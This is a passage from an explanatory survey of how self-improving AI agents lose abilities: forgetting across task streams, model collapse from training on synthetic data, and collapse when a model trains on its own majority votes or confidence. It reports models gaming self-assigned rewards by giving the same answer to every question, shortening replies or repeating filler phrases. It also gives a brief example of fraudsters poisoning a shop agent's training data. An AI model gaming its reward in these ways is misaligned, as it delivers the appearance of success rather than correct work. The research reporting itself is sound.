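The 11-point gap on simple tasks is the paper's most striking result, but it doesn't measure forgetting because the table compares two adapted workflows and omits the score of the workflow they both started from. An original score of 42% would mean that the unprotected workflow forgot nothing and the protected one improved, while 55% would mean that both got worse.

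The protected workflow also did almost 10 points better on complex tasks, mostly because of the retail ones. Describing aims and common failures could improve a workflow on all tasks, so its lead on simple tasks may not come from retention. With GPT-5 nano, the protected workflow also led on both kinds of task, by 8.9 points on simple ones and 3.9 on complex ones.

The samples were also small, with 14 simple tasks for airlines, 30 for retail and 24 for telecoms, and the experimenters evaluated each workflow once. The percentages correspond to 27 successes out of 68 without protection and 35 with it. By a rough calculation that treats the tasks as independent, two equally good workflows would differ by at least eight successes about one time in five. The description of how checks accumulate is plausible, and the protected workflow did stay more compact, but the experiment doesn't establish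 how much the checks reduced the agent's ability.

### Whether one mechanism explains all of this

Yu and colleagues attribute the losses in all four channels to "destructive interference", in which an update made only for new tasks damages structures that old tasks need. The library's rule, the consolidation of notes and the workflow search do all share this feature, since each runs without a check that the agent can still handle gift cards.

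The damage happens in different ways, though, and the curvature formula applies only to the weights. The remedies also differ and can conflict. Enlarging the library prevents evictions but makes more entries compete at retrieval. Better retrieval can recover a note that other notes had crowded out, but not a date that a summary omitted. Neither remedy removes an unnecessary check from the workflow. Forgetting therefore seems better described as several mechanisms with a common cause in how developers choose updates.

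If the shop keeps old versions of its agent's skills, notes and workflow, it can restore a single deleted skill without undoing everything the agent has learned since. A retention test can show when a skill needs to be restored.

### Scores on streams of tasks

Many benchmarks for adaptive agents measure whether experience helps with later tasks rather than whether the agent keeps earlier abilities. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) has agents work through five streams of 100 subtasks, revising their skills as they go, and compares the results with independent attempts at the same subtasks. An agent could do well even if it deleted an early skill that no later subtask needs. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, AgentCL uses controlled streams of coding, research and reasoning tasks to test memory and the ability to combine lessons from different tasks.

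Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, compare an agent that keeps its experience with the same agent starting afresh on every problem. They divide the difference by the room for improvement:

gain = (score with experience − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

If a fresh agent scores 40 out of 100 and an experienced one scores 55, the gain is 15 of the 60 points still available, or 25%. The best result across six domains was 25.4%, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with only its past conversations in the prompt. With GPT-5.4, the same method gained 20.1%, while ACE, which maintains a written playbook, gained 8.6% at more than three times the cost. Dedicated memory systems did not always do worse, as Mem0 gained 20.2%.

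Asawa and colleagues also split the gain into two parts. "Stability" is the gain on the first problem after conditions change, when the agent has only earlier experience to rely on, and "plasticity" is the gain afterwards. ACE and GPT-5.4 with past conversations showed almost no stability. Low stability doesn't necessarily mean forgetting, because an agent may remember a lesson that doesn't apply to the new conditions.

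The poker task comes closer to a retention test, since two of its three opponents return later. Claude Sonnet 4.6 won about 115 big blinds (the game's standard bet) over 120 hands when it kept a notepad, compared with 317 when it started each hand afresh. It gained slightly from having its full past conversations, so the notes themselves seem to have misled it, although the fresh condition was run only once.

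In another example, an agent forecast sales for a fictional furniture retailer. It concluded from one year's feedback that it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed in New York, so it flattened its five-year forecast. The next year it concluded that it had underestimated them and predicted growth of about 16% a year. It still had the earlier sales evidence but gave too much weight to the latest result.

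When researchers do measure forgetting on a stream of tasks, it can be very small. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) adapts the system around a fixed model over four successive sets of questions, on topics including logic and school mathematics. The version that favoured new learning finished with an average score of 76.1% and average forgetting of 0.4%. A version with a stricter requirement to retain old abilities finished at 70.7%, so the requirement lowered the score by more than the forgetting it could have prevented. The sets of questions are quite different, which probably makes it easier to keep their lessons apart. A shop's refund cases are more alike, so the right note may be harder for its agent to retrieve.

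## Model collapse from training on a model's own outputs

An agent can also lose an ability when it has no new task to learn and its environment hasn't changed. Suppose the shop's developer trains a model on conversations that human staff had with customers, has the model write new conversations, and trains a second model only on those. The developer then trains a third model on the second model's conversations, and so on. Each later model can learn only from what the previous one happened to write.

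Each round is called a generation, and data that a model has written are called synthetic. If p₀ is the distribution of real conversations and pₜ is what model t generates, the recursion is

pₜ₊₁ = the model fitted to n samples from pₜ

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) defines model collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set, so that later models represent reality inaccurately. In early collapse, a model loses information about rare cases, the tails of the distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies much less.

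### How a rare case disappears

Suppose one conversation in 1,000 is a customs dispute and every generation trains on 1,000 conversations. Suppose also that each model learns the exact proportions in its training data. The chance that 1,000 conversations include no customs dispute is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. If that happens, the next model gives customs disputes a probability of zero, and no later model can bring them back. The chance that they have disappeared rises to about 53% after two generations and 84% after ten.

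The sampling is unbiased, so customs disputes keep their 0.1% share when averaged over many such loops, because a few loops end up with far too many of them. But within each loop, the share keeps changing until it reaches either zero or 100%, where it stays. Shumailov and colleagues prove that a category with initial probability q eventually disappears with probability 1 − q, which is 99.9% for customs disputes. In the remaining 0.1% of loops, every conversation ends up about customs.

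Total collapse, when only one category remains, takes much longer than the first losses. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out that the expected time to reach it grows in proportion to the number of samples per generation. They calculate that if training on all public text followed this simple process, people could train trillions of models before noticing that total collapse had begun. A shop with 1,000 conversations would get there much sooner, and customs disputes would disappear from its data long before everything else did.

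### How variety shrinks

The same thing can happen to a numerical quantity, such as the size of the shop's partial refunds. Suppose the refunds follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and each generation fits a new curve to 100 refunds drawn from the previous one. Maximum likelihood fitting picks the curve that makes the sample most probable. It estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean, which is never larger than the average squared distance from the true mean. For a sample of size n, the estimate is therefore too small on average, by a factor of (n − 1)/n. With n = 100, each generation keeps 99% of the previous variance on average, so after 100 generations the average variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

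A typical loop retains less variance than this average, because the variance changes by a random factor in each generation and a few loops with unusually high variance raise the average. The median after 100 generations is about 13% of the original variance. Correcting the bias by dividing by n − 1 keeps the average at 100%, but the median still falls to about 36%.

Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the corrected estimate, yet the expected squared distance between the fitted curve and the original grows without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues trace the growing distance to the mean, which wanders randomly away from its true value. In a typical loop the mean eventually settles, because its steps shrink along with the variance, but in the rare loops with a huge variance it wanders so far that these loops dominate the average squared distance.

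*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) gives a similar result for the variance when the mean is known. The expected squared error of the estimated variance grows without limit, even as the probability that the estimate is close to zero approaches 100%. Average error is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen to a single agent.

### The experiment on language models

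In both examples, the only error comes from the finite sample. Shumailov and colleagues call this statistical approximation error and consider it the main cause of collapse. They also identify functional expressivity error, which arises when a model can't represent the data, as when a single bell curve is fitted to refunds that cluster around both €5 and €200. A third kind, functional approximation error, comes from the training procedure, which may not find the best model even with unlimited data. Each generation's errors enter the next generation's training data, where they can combine and grow.

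Shumailov and colleagues tested whether language models collapse using OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million weights, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They divided the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, then used a model trained on the articles to continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced a synthetic dataset as large as the original, on which they trained the next model. They repeated the whole experiment five times and published sample text up to generation 9.

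The paper measures perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. A perplexity of 34 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125m's perplexity fell from 115 to 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations kept none of the original data, the paper reports a loss "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean that perplexity rose from 20 to 28 or that it rose by 20 to 28 points. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated from a graph in an earlier version of the paper that the final perplexity was 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. Performance fell only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data.

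Later models produced more of the sequences to which the first model assigned high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Given a passage about the architects of church towers, the first model continued with more about churches, while the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalizing repetition didn't help, and it doubled the perplexity compared with the original.

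Part of this effect may come from how the models generated text. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of drawing them at random. Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025), in *FORTIFAI*, point out that such methods would overrepresent common text even if the model had learned the real distribution perfectly. A shop agent that always gives its most likely reply would also overrepresent common replies.

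### Replacing data or adding to them

Developers usually keep at least some of their real data after training a model, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared two training loops. In one, each generation's synthetic data replaced the previous dataset. In the other, it was added to the original data and the synthetic data from every earlier generation.

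"Is Model Collapse Inevitable?" (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) compares replacing earlier training data with a model's outputs and adding the outputs to that data. The experiments used language models with 9 to 125 million weights, trained on simple children's stories from the TinyStories dataset. Each generation started from a new, untrained model. When the data was replaced, loss on the original kind of story rose from one generation to the next. When the data accumulated, loss stayed level or fell. This held for every model size tested. Accumulation also gave the models more data, so another experiment replaced the data but made each synthetic set as large as the accumulated one would have been. The models still got worse, though more slowly.

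GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the TinyStories dataset. In such experiments, "real" data means the data the model is supposed to match, whether people or models wrote it.

Linear regression shows why accumulation helps. Suppose each generation estimates the effects of d inputs from T examples whose outcomes include random noise with variance σ². The next generation's outcomes are the model's predictions with new noise added. With replacement, the expected error after n generations is

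n · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

Each generation adds the same amount of error. With accumulation, the error is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) · σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The data from generation i make up only 1/i of the dataset when they arrive, so their noise moves the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Larger synthetic datasets without the old data fall between the two, because generation i then adds 1/i as much error, and the sum of 1/i grows slowly but without limit. With d = 10, T = 111 and σ² = 1, the errors are:

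| Generations | Replace | Replace with ever larger synthetic sets | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

Accumulation also protects the customs disputes from disappearing. If the original 1,000 conversations include at least one, it stays in the dataset, so a perfect learner can never give this category a probability of zero. The category's share can still shrink, and accumulation can't add a category that the original sample missed.

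The results were less clear for other kinds of model. With accumulation, a model that generates the shapes of molecules kept a roughly constant loss over eight generations. An image model trained on photographs of faces still got slowly worse and seemed to stop generating details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier experiment by Martínez and colleagues in which a different image model got worse quickly despite accumulation.

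### Whether a little synthetic data already does harm

A model's error can stop growing and still be higher than it would have been with real data. Alemohammad and colleagues found that an image model's error doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off, which they called collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same graph as evidence that accumulation prevents collapse rather than merely delaying it.

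Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, object that even a small share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. They also study linear regression, but with a single round of training on a mixture of real and synthetic data. Let p be the share of synthetic data and c² the average squared difference between what the synthetic and real data say the answer should be. With n examples in total, and n much larger than d, the error is approximately

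σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduces the first term towards zero but leaves the second unchanged. For example, if d = 10, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, the first term is 0.01 with 1,000 examples. A synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error, a share of 10% adds 0.01 and doubles it, and a share of 50% adds 0.25. With 100,000 examples, the first term falls to 0.0001, so even a 1% share doubles the error.

Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean this limit on improvement, which is why they can say that 1% synthetic data is enough to cause it. A shop training on a thousand conversations would hardly notice the effect of 1%, but a company training on trillions of tokens might if the synthetic data were poor enough.

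This result is compatible with the one on accumulation because the two papers address different questions. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ask whether the error grows without bound over many generations, while Dohmatob and colleagues hold the quality of the synthetic data fixed and ask whether adding more of it keeps reducing the error, as real data would. The first model in the table has an error of 0.10. If the developer adds an unlimited number of examples from that model, the next model's error will approach 0.10. The error remains bounded, which is consistent with the first paper, but more data of this kind won't reduce it, which is consistent with the second.

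Their experiments are stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its final size. With images of handwritten digits, the benefit of more data slowed and then levelled off as the synthetic share rose. With GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, moderate shares of good synthetic text slowed improvement, but the researchers expected an eventual plateau and did not observe one. Among models trained only on synthetic stories, larger ones did better with fewer than 10 billion tokens and worse with more than 30 billion.

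Dohmatob and colleagues also show that giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the limit. As the dataset grows, the best weight for them approaches zero. This result depends on having plenty of real data, since the number of real examples grows with the total. It doesn't imply that a shop with only fifty real customs disputes should ignore synthetic ones.

### Eight meanings of collapse

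Much of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers, and in some papers the definition changes without notice. The table applies those definitions to the results above.

| What "collapse" means | Where it occurs |
|---|---|
| Error on real data rises catastrophically | Unclear for OPT-125m, since papers seldom set a threshold |
| Error rises at all | Regression and the face model, even with accumulation |
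| Error grows without limit | Regression and the bell curve, with replacement |
| Variance falls towards zero | The bell curve, with replacement |
| More data help less than they should | Dohmatob and colleagues' mixtures |
| Common types of data disappear or merge | The face model, with replacement |
| Rare cases disappear | Customs disputes, with replacement |
| Output appears that real data would never contain | OPT-125m's later generations |

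The fifth definition comes from an earlier paper by Dohmatob's group, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), which treats collapse as a change in scaling laws, the regular relationships between a model's error and the amount of data. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still lacks a common definition.

*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (Shi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes another symptom in a series of image generators, each trained on the previous one's pictures. The early generators produced new pictures, but later ones mostly copied pictures from their training data. The number of training pictures stayed the same, but the pictures became more tightly clustered, which made them easier to memorize. The shift to copying happened much sooner than any fall in variance to near zero. Choosing a more varied set of pictures for each round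 slowed this shift.

Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that catastrophic or unlimited growth in error is unlikely when companies train large models on web data, because those companies keep their old data and collect more. They do expect some rare cases to disappear, though they can't say how many or how fast. They also note that research on accumulation has mostly measured average error, which leaves open how well accumulation protects rare cases. Two of the four researchers, Schaeffer and Koyejo, also worked on the accumulation paper, so their view doesn't independently confirm its findings.

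Their reassurance applies less well to a small adaptive agent. They set aside some results because no leading company trains each new model from the weights of the last one, but a shop agent might be trained this way every night. The shop may also have to delete old conversations, which would make it realistic to assume that new data replaces old data.

### Mode collapse, neural collapse and data poisoning

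Mode collapse, a well-known problem in generative adversarial networks, can develop in a single training run on real data, without the network training on its own outputs. These networks pair an image generator with a second network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. Sometimes the generator can get its images classified as real by producing only a few kinds, so it stops producing the others. The outputs may look like those of a collapsed model, and one of the eight definitions of model collapse uses the name "mode collapse" for the loss of common types.

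Neural collapse is largely unrelated to model collapse, despite the similar name. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe neural collapse as a pattern that appears late in the training of classifiers. The network's internal representations of all images in a class converge on one point, and the points for different classes move as far apart as possible, which often helps the classifier.

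Model collapse requires no attacker, unlike data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful training examples. Fraudsters might poison the data by staging hundreds of friendly conversations in which the agent pays out without a photograph, hoping that the developer will train on them. Model collapse also differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses what it learned earlier because it learns something new.

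### How much fresh data is enough

Without any real data after the first generation, the synthetic datasets must keep growing. Xu, He and Cheng show this by estimating the mean of a bell curve with a known variance of 1. If the original sample has n examples and generation t produces nₜ synthetic ones, the expected squared error after T rounds of fitting is

1/n + 1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + … + 1/nₜ₋₁ (summed up to t = T)

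With 100 examples in every round, the error after 100 rounds is 1, a hundred times what it was after the first. If the synthetic dataset doubles each round, the error never exceeds 0.02, but doubling is more than necessary. Xu, He and Cheng prove that, for a broad class of models, the dataset has to grow faster than linearly with the round number t, for example with t², and faster still if the estimates are substantially biased. If a model is retrained every night, growth with t² would make the synthetic dataset 900 times as large after a month, and all that text would only preserve what the original sample contained.

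A steady supply of real data is more efficient. Suppose a share r of the n examples in each round is fresh and real, and the rest come from the latest model. In the same bell-curve example, the model's error shrinks by a factor of (1 − r)² in each round before sampling adds 1/n, so it settles at

1/(n(2r − r²))

With 10% fresh data, the error settles at 5.3/n, compared with 1/n if all the data were real. Training on the fresh 10% alone would give 10/n, so the synthetic data help, because they retain information from earlier real data. With 1% fresh data, the error settles at about 50/n. In this example, any constant share of fresh data keeps the error from growing without limit, but the error can still be large if the share is small.

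To keep rare cases in the training data, the developer needs to consider the number of real examples, not just their percentage. Suppose one in 1,000 real conversations is a customs dispute. If a training round has 1,000 conversations and 100 are fresh, the chance that the fresh ones include a customs dispute is only 9.5%. Raising that chance to 95% would take about 3,000 fresh conversations per round.

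Zibakhsh Shabgahi and colleagues trained language models, such as Llama 3.2 with one billion weights, in six stages. At each stage they added new human text and had the latest model rewrite everything from earlier stages, so the share of fresh text gradually fell from 100% to about 15%. They didn't reliably observe collapse with fewer than six stages. They also tried a loss function that ignores tokens to which the model already gives a high probability, because a model tends to give especially high probabilities to its own text. By their measure, models trained this way could use more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

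The source of synthetic data can matter more than its share. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that train on one another's outputs. In its theory, a model collapses if it can receive data, directly or through other models, from a model that has no stable source. But a model that trains only on synthetic data can avoid collapse if the model that generates the data keeps learning from stable sources. A shop could therefore safely train a small model on replies from a larger one that continues to learn from staff conversations. Adding data from a third model that trains only on its own outputs could make the small model collapse.

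### An agent that trains on its own logs

A shop agent that trains on its logs differs from these models because real customers write half of each conversation. A customer may bring a customs dispute tomorrow even if last night's training data contained none. The distribution of requests therefore doesn't narrow just because the agent learned from a small sample, though the agent's behavior can affect who contacts the shop.

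The replies have no such protection. An approach the agent never tries can't appear in its logs, so it can disappear permanently, as the customs disputes did in the first example. Staff who take over difficult conversations could bring it back if the developer includes their replies in the training data. The shop has an advantage over companies that collect text from the web because it can record who wrote each reply.

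The developer will probably also train only on successful conversations. Most of the experiments above didn't filter their data in this way, and Dohmatob and colleagues noted in 2024 that rigorous study of filtering was still lacking. What it would do to the shop agent is therefore a matter of inference. If pᵢ is the share of replies that take approach i and sᵢ is its success rate, training on successes alone gives

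new pᵢ = pᵢsᵢ / (sum of pⱼsⱼ over all approaches)

Suppose the agent answers complaints about cracked mugs with a refund in 50% of cases, a replacement in 30% and store credit in 20%. Suppose also that these succeed 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, respectively. After ten rounds, the shares are 82%, 15% and 3%, and overall success has risen from 83% to 88%.

Sampling error doesn't cause this narrowing, so larger logs won't prevent it. If refunds are the best answer for everyone, the narrowing may just be learning. But if some customers need a replacement and the agent can't tell who they are, it will gradually stop offering the only answer that works for them. Its answers become less varied even as its average error falls, so whether it has collapsed depends on which of the eight definitions is used.

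Filtering also removes more of the difficult requests. Suppose the agent resolves 30% of customs disputes and 95% of everything else. Customs disputes are 0.1% of requests but only about 0.03% of successful conversations. A sample of 1,000 successful conversations therefore has a 73% chance of including none, compared with 37% for 1,000 unfiltered conversations. New disputes keep arriving, but the agent rarely learns from one. If its success rate on them falls further, it will have even fewer good examples.

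A developer can counter this by reserving a fixed number of training examples for each kind of request and using staff replies where there are too few. Keeping old logs would also help if someone removes those that follow outdated rules. Both measures work only if the shop can tell which conversations succeeded, and that is much harder if the agent grades itself instead of relying on customers and staff.

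## Collapse when a model rewards itself

A developer who can't tell which conversations succeeded may let the model score them. This self-assigned reward is based on the model's own answers or confidence, with no outside check. The most common kind uses a majority vote among those answers.

Suppose a customer returns two items from a discounted set of five. The agent works out the refund eight times and gets €12 five times, €15 twice and €10 once. The training program treats the most common answer, €12, as correct without checking it. It gives a reward of 1 to the five replies with that answer and 0 to the other three, then updates the weights to make the rewarded replies more likely. It does this for many requests, then repeats the procedure with the updated model, whose answers may differ.

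The method can work because a model's most common answer is often correct. But the reward measures agreement among the model's answers, which can be consistent and still wrong.

### Ten questions learned separately

Suppose the agent trains on ten questions. For six of them, its most common answer is right, and it gives that answer 60% of the time. For the other four, its most common answer is wrong. It gives that answer 50% of the time and the right one 30% of the time. A single reply is therefore right 48% of the time on average.

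He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what the reward does to one question. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.) If a KL penalty of strength β keeps the model near its present policy, the best response to a given vote is

new odds of the commonest answer = e^(1/β) × old odds

A real update moves in the same direction but goes only part of the way. The table shows the chance of a correct answer if each round doubles the odds of the most common answer and the agent learns each question separately.

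| Rounds | Six questions | Four questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 30% | 48% |
| 1 | 75% | 20% | 53% |
| 2 | 86% | 12% | 56% |
| 5 | 98% | 2% | 60% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 60% |

The untrained agent could already have scored 60% by answering each question many times and choosing the most common answer. Training only makes a single reply as accurate as that method, and the agent now never gives the right answer to four of the questions. Before training, each attempt at one of those four had a 30% chance of being right, so eight attempts would have included the right answer 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸). After training, a member of staff choosing the best of eight replies could not find the right answer because none of them would contain it.

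He et al. tested this on four maths problems, training on one at a time and sampling 1,024 answers for each vote. The answer that was most common at the start had 7% to 15% of the votes, kept its lead throughout, and had at least 98.5% after 50 steps. In another test, they trained a model separately on each of 25 problems with a reward for confidence. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three of them.

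*When Models Judge Themselves* (2026) describes how repeated voting can amplify a wrong answer's slight early lead until that answer dominates. According to *Simplify, Agree, Distill* (2026), voting fails mainly on problems where the model is uncertain, which are also the ones it could learn most from.

### Early gains and sudden collapse

On large sets of questions, the result can be much worse than in the table. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model with seven billion weights, by majority vote. At every step, the model answered each of 16 maths problems 32 times. The researchers measured its accuracy on three sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

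The model's accuracy peaked at about twice its level before training. On two of the three training sets, this peak matched that of a model trained by RL with correct answers. The third set, DAPO, has about 17,000 harder problems. Accuracy there peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the level that RL with correct answers eventually reached, and then collapsed, while the model trained with correct answers kept improving.

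During the collapse, the self-assigned reward jumped and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. After 1,200 steps, the model answered "1" to every problem, with incoherent text around the answer. Repeating the same answer earns the highest possible reward because identical answers always agree.

The early success is also surprising because many of the votes are wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) compares individual updates in five models and finds that voting errors push the weights in different directions on different questions, so they largely cancel out when an update averages over many questions. Randomly replacing up to 30% of correct labels with wrong ones left the direction of the update intact, but changing the same share by a common rule destroyed it. Models trained on correct answers still did better on new problems.

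### The same answer to every question

A model can collapse even while its reasoning remains sound. *Co-rewarding* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a model trained by majority vote. Asked to simplify a fraction and add its numerator and denominator, the model correctly reached 109/33 and the sum 142, then gave 0 as its final answer.

A network uses the same weights for all its questions, so a change that makes an answer such as "0" slightly more likely everywhere can cause "0" to win the vote on a few of them. Training then reinforces that change through many questions at once. If the model learned each question separately, "0" could not take over every question, because it would win only where it was already the most common answer.

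Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, turns this into a model with two possible answers. Suppose the shop agent must either refund or refuse each of N requests. Let zᵢ be the log-odds of a refund for request i. It depends partly on a weight used only for that request and partly on one shared by all of them, with λ as the strength of the shared influence. If η is the step size, the average update changes zᵢ by

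(η/N) · F(pᵢ) + ηλ² · (average of F over all requests)

Here pᵢ is the probability of a refund. With three replies in each vote, F(p) = p(1 − p)(2p − 1). The first term strengthens the request's own majority answer, and the second moves every request towards the same answer.

Suppose the agent gives a refund 60% of the time on half the requests and 40% of the time on the rest. F is 0.048 for the first group and −0.048 for the second, so the shared push is zero. If chance raises both probabilities by two percentage points, F becomes 0.057 at 62% and −0.039 at 42%, and the shared push is towards more refunds. If the probabilities start at 90% and 10%, the same increase gives 0.062 and −0.080, and the shared push is towards fewer refunds. With votes of three, a shared bias therefore grows while the agent is undecided, with probabilities between about 21% and 79%, and shrinks once it is more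 confident.

The outcome depends on which process is faster. Each request gets only 1/N of the training, so a larger set takes longer to become confident and gives the shared bias more time to grow. Collapse occurs above roughly this number of questions:

ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln[F*/F(p)])

δ is the size of the initial bias and F* is the highest value of F, about 0.096. With δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.1, the threshold is about 660 questions if the agent starts at 60% and 40%, and about 3,400 if it starts at 70% and 30%.

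He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority vote. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but the model collapsed with 512 or more. The result was the same when they repeated the runs with 32, 128 and 512 problems from three random starts. In another run with 32 problems, the model improved on other problems even though almost all its initial majority votes were wrong. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally.

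Ding directly tested the shared direction in a small Transformer, the kind of network that underlies language models. Removing it prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. But forecasts from the network's initial state underestimated how often it would collapse and were no better than always predicting collapse. The mechanism is well supported, but developers can't yet use it to work out how many questions are safe.

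### Rewards for confidence

Other self-assigned rewards measure how confident the model is in the words it writes, without requiring a vote. He and colleagues compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, after tuning the settings for each, and found three patterns of failure.

| Reward | What earns a high reward | How the model failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreement with the commonest final answer | Gradual decline |
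| Self-certainty | Next-word probabilities far from uniform, averaged over the reply | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high product of the probabilities of all the words | Very short replies |
| Two entropy rewards | Low uncertainty, averaged over the reply | Repetition |

The formulas explain the shortening and the repetition. If every word has a probability of 90%, a ten-word reply has a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, while a 100-word reply has a probability of 0.003%. The shop agent could therefore raise its reward by writing "Refund sent" without the amount and date.

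An entropy reward averages over the words instead of multiplying their probabilities, so it doesn't penalize longer replies in the same way. If a reply has 100 words, each with a probability of 90%, the average log-probability is −0.105. If the agent then adds 900 words by repeating "thank you for your patience", each with a probability of 99%, the average rises to −0.020. The agent therefore gets a higher reward for repeating the phrase than for resolving the complaint.

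Majority voting avoids both problems because it compares final answers, and self-certainty seems to sharpen the model less aggressively. Neither method failed within one pass through the data, but when He et al. trained for longer and varied the temperature, batch size, KL penalty and number of answers per question, nearly every setting eventually degraded. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes.

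The starting model also affects how accurate the rewards remain. A Qwen model first trained on worked reasoning still gave mostly accurate rewards at the end of training, whereas a related base model's reward accuracy had fallen close to zero by step 200. He et al. propose using the time until collapse to predict how much a model would gain from RL with correct answers. Their test defines collapse by comparing self-assigned rewards with true ones, so it would require some correct answers, although they present it as needing none.

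### Keeping the answers varied

RL can make answers less varied even when the rewards are right, because wrong answers become rarer. In experiments by He and colleagues, training on majority votes reduced variety faster than training on correct answers. To keep answers more varied, a developer can add an exploration bonus, which rewards uncommon answers.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, calculate how large the bonus must be. Suppose seven of eight answers agree and one differs. The seven earn 1 each and the other earns 0. The bonus gives each answer c · ln(1/s), where s is its share of the group, so the odd answer gets c · ln 8 and the others get c · ln(8/7). The odd answer comes out ahead if

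c · ln 8 > 1 + c · ln(8/7)

This simplifies to c > 1/ln 7, or about 0.51. Below that value, the leading answer keeps gaining.

The threshold also depends on when the program adds the bonus. GRPO, the RL method described earlier, divides rewards by their standard deviation within the group, which is √7/8 here. This triples the leading answer's advantage. If the program adds the bonus after that division, c must exceed about 1.4 to keep varied answers from collapsing and 1.55 to reverse a collapse.

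Hwang and Hwang tested these predictions with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 maths problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on half of them. After 200 steps without a bonus, one answer made up at least 95% of the samples on 66% to 79% of the problems that were undecided at the start. Adding a bonus (c = 0.6) before the division reduced this to at most 2%, while adding the same bonus after the division left it at 62% to 77%.

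With the bonus, the model got at least one of 32 attempts right on 71.0% of problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But the bonus made single answers less accurate, with 36.5% right compared with 48.1% without it. Before training, single-answer accuracy was 35.4%.

A separate model then chose the best of 32 answers. Its choice was right 56.9% of the time for the model trained with the bonus, 52.6% for the one trained without it and 60.3% for the untrained model. A developer with a good way to choose among answers would have done better not to train on these problems. However, the problems were unusually unfavourable to voting, and the test used only one family of models.

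This kind of bonus also can't correct a wrong majority answer. Hwang and Hwang prove that if exploration treats all answers alike and the model learns each question separately, the answers keep their original ranking. In the ten-question example, the right answer to the last four would keep some probability but stay in second place. Sharing weights across questions can change the ranking, though not necessarily for the better. Hwang and Hwang trained a language model on 64 multiple-choice questions, and it mostly settled on the same letter for all of them.

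### Stopping early and changing the vote

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy falls. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 170 problems with known answers, and used them to choose the stopping point. Accuracy on the other tests was close to its peak at that step. A shop could do the same if its staff resolved a few hundred requests. However, stopping early only preserves the initial gain.

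Another remedy is to take the votes once, from the starting model, and never update them. Answering "0" to everything then gets no reward on most questions, because the stored answers don't change with the model. In Shafayat and colleagues' experiment, this made training much more stable and gave similar performance to updating the votes. However, wrong labels stay wrong even as the model improves.

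The researchers also trained on only the easiest third of DAPO. Accuracy didn't collapse in three passes through this subset and reached about the same level as RL with correct answers on the full set. They could select these problems without knowing the correct answers, by measuring how often the starting model gave the same answer to each one. But the reward quickly approached its maximum, so the model may have had little left to learn, and the researchers say collapse could still occur with longer training.

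*Co-rewarding* changes where the vote comes from. In its first version, a larger model rephrases each question, and an answer to one wording is rewarded if it matches the most common answer to the other. This makes it harder to earn a reward through a quirk of one wording. In the second version, the votes come from a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow the current model's. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on about 14,000 DAPO problems. GSM8K is the easiest of the three tests and AIME 2024 the hardest.

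| Source of the reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.2% | 71.2% | 4.6% |
| Majority vote | 64.1% | 73.4% | 9.2% |
| Vote on the rephrased question | 75.9% | 73.8% | 10.6% |
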